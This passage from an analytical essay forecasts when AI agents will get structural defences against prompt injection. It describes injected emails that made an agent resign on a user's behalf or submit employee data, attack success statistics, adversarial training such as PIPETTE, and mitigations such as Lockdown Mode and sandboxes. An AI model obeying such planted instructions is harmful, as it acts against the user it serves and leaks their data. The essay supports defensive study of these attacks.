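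In one of these attacks, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on her behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this one. It wants people to trust the agent "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". In March 2026 OpenAI said it expected a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person could.

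Models have become more resistant to injection attacks. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resistance to indirect injection. That would still let through about one attack in 35, and a real attacker can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be 99%, so some targets withstood repeated attacks, though most did not.

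More training data doesn't always help. In the experiments Zorz describes, researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. At worst, new attacks hijacked the first copy in 47.5% of 40 difficult tasks and the second in 27.5%.

The researchers built a system called PIPETTE to produce more varied training attacks. It rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The trained agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. These results are good evidence that training can still improve, but they cover only small models and a small set of tasks.

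Better training could also delay the structural milestones. After Mozilla made it harder for websites to detect visited links in 2010, it had less reason to redesign how the browser stored them. If training makes attacks on agents rare but still possible, companies may decide customers would rather have more features than a security guarantee.

### The case that nobody will fully solve it

In the same December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

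OpenAI's experience with real attacks supports this. One prompt injection from 2025 looked like a routine email about a company restructuring, with a request to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests. A filter that looks for malicious wording would find little in it. OpenAI compares spotting such emails to spotting a lie without the necessary context.

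But a structural defence can work even if the model can be fooled. OpenAI illustrates this with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the amount. The same approach could meet all four milestones even if prompt injection remained unsolved.

### Narrow agents, and the pull of usefulness

Narrow agents may get strong limits well before general ones. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. With a general agent, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request that can change at any time. A company could write exact rules for an agent that reads invoices and drafts payments, but not for one that must handle any request its user makes.

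The browser record gives this view some support, because Google protected login sites on Android before it could protect every site. An invoice agent with strict limits on email and files could plausibly be in ordinary use by 2028. It wouldn't count towards the connected-accounts milestone, because that milestone concerns the leading products, which are general assistants.

The more pessimistic expectation is that usefulness will take priority over safety because of the competitive pressure that Eric Lawrence of Microsoft describes. Consistent with this, OpenAI presents the strict limits of Lockdown Mode as something for people "willing to trade elements of product functionality", and says some users may be comfortable with risks that the industry hasn't fully addressed. Competitive pressure explains better than any technical obstacle why existing limits are off by default, and it accounts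 for much of the chance that connected accounts will still lack them after 2033.

### Published forecasts

Forecasters don't seem to have asked when structural defences will arrive. The closest questions are about attacks or about models.

At a machine learning conference in 2025, Matthew Jagielski asked 22 researchers for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. The most common answers were malicious code and stolen data (Jagielski, 2025, *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*). He remembered only one person mentioning defences, Edoardo Debenedetti, who led the work on CaMeL. Jagielski took the others' silence to mean they expected nobody to solve the problem in 2025, either because no defence existed or because nobody would deploy it.

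Yiming Zhang, one of the researchers, guessed that prompt injection would cause less than $10 million in damage by the end of 2025, because people wouldn't give agents broad enough access to do much harm. That reasoning is weaker now that millions of people have connected agents to their own accounts.

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini encouraged people to test their confidence by making predictions. Someone later turned one of his questions into a play-money market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*. Traders bet on when a leading model that anyone can download will withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection about as reliably as Linux or Chrome withstands attacks. A copy of the market from September 2025 shows a 51% chance of this happening by January 2027 and an 83% chance by January 2030.

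Very little money was at stake, even play money, so these figures are weak evidence of informed opinion. The 51% now looks too high, because persistent attackers still succeeded against even the small open models hardened with PIPETTE. A positive result would be a success for training, and could come without any of the structural milestones being reached.

### What to do until then

Users can limit what an attacker would gain. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites unless the task needs an account, and avoiding broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. When an agent asks for approval, the user should check the recipient, the amount and the data being sent rather than rely on the agent's explanation, because an attacker may have influenced it.

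A separate account helps as well. Someone who wants an agent to track her deliveries could give it its own email address and forward only receipts there. An injection in a receipt could then expose other receipts, but not her medical letters or password resets. Similarly, a payment card with a low limit would cap how much an injection could make the agent spend.

For sensitive documents, Lockdown Mode is worth the lost features. Willison (2026) said it looked "really good". He describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Lockdown Mode restricts the last. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

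**Companies** can enforce more controls on agents than individuals can. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points companies that deploy agents to established controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted part of a computer. OpenAI says it runs its own persistent agents with sandboxes, automatic review, monitoring and separate identities. A separate identity lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the employee it works for, and tell from the logs which of the two did something. Companies can also cap payments, let agents draft messages but not send them, and ask for confirmation only when an action is hard to undo, so that staff don't learn to approve everything.

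**Policymakers** have less evidence, and it seems too early to require a particular design when the best ones are a few months old and have been tested mostly by their inventors. They could require agent makers to publish which limits are enforced in code by default, and to let outside teams attack those limits. People could then check the milestones without guessing from a browser's behaviour. Once a workable design exists, a deadline might help, as the Meltdown disclosure date did for Linux. For now, public agencies that buy agents can require separate accounts and narrow permissions in their contracts.

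### What would move the dates

The estimate for most products should move into 2027 if Google confirms that Chrome's separate list of read-only origins is on by default and two or three competitors announce similar limits. A costly attack on many users, or a regulator's deadline for agents that spend money, could have the same effect. The estimate for connected accounts should come forward by a year or two if an independent group finds that PACE or ROPE stops adaptive attacks and still completes most AgentDyn tasks. It should also come forward if the common standards for connecting tools begin to require labels showing where data came from.

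OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels are a more ambiguous sign. The company attaches them to features such as internet access for its coding agent, and plans to remove them once security advances make the risks acceptable for general use. If it removes a label while turning on a code-level limit for everyone, that is evidence that the structural milestones will arrive earlier. If it removes a label because a newly trained model scores better in tests, the milestones may be further away, since OpenAI would have less reason to add limits.

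The estimates should move later if faithful versions of CaMeL or Progent do as badly as the simplified ones in *INFUSE*, or if an adaptive attack succeeds using only actions that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues name that attack as the next one to try. Most products could also still lack strong limits in 2030 if Google lets its agent use more origins because too many tasks fail, or if Dots and Muse gain access to more accounts without new rules about what may pass between them.
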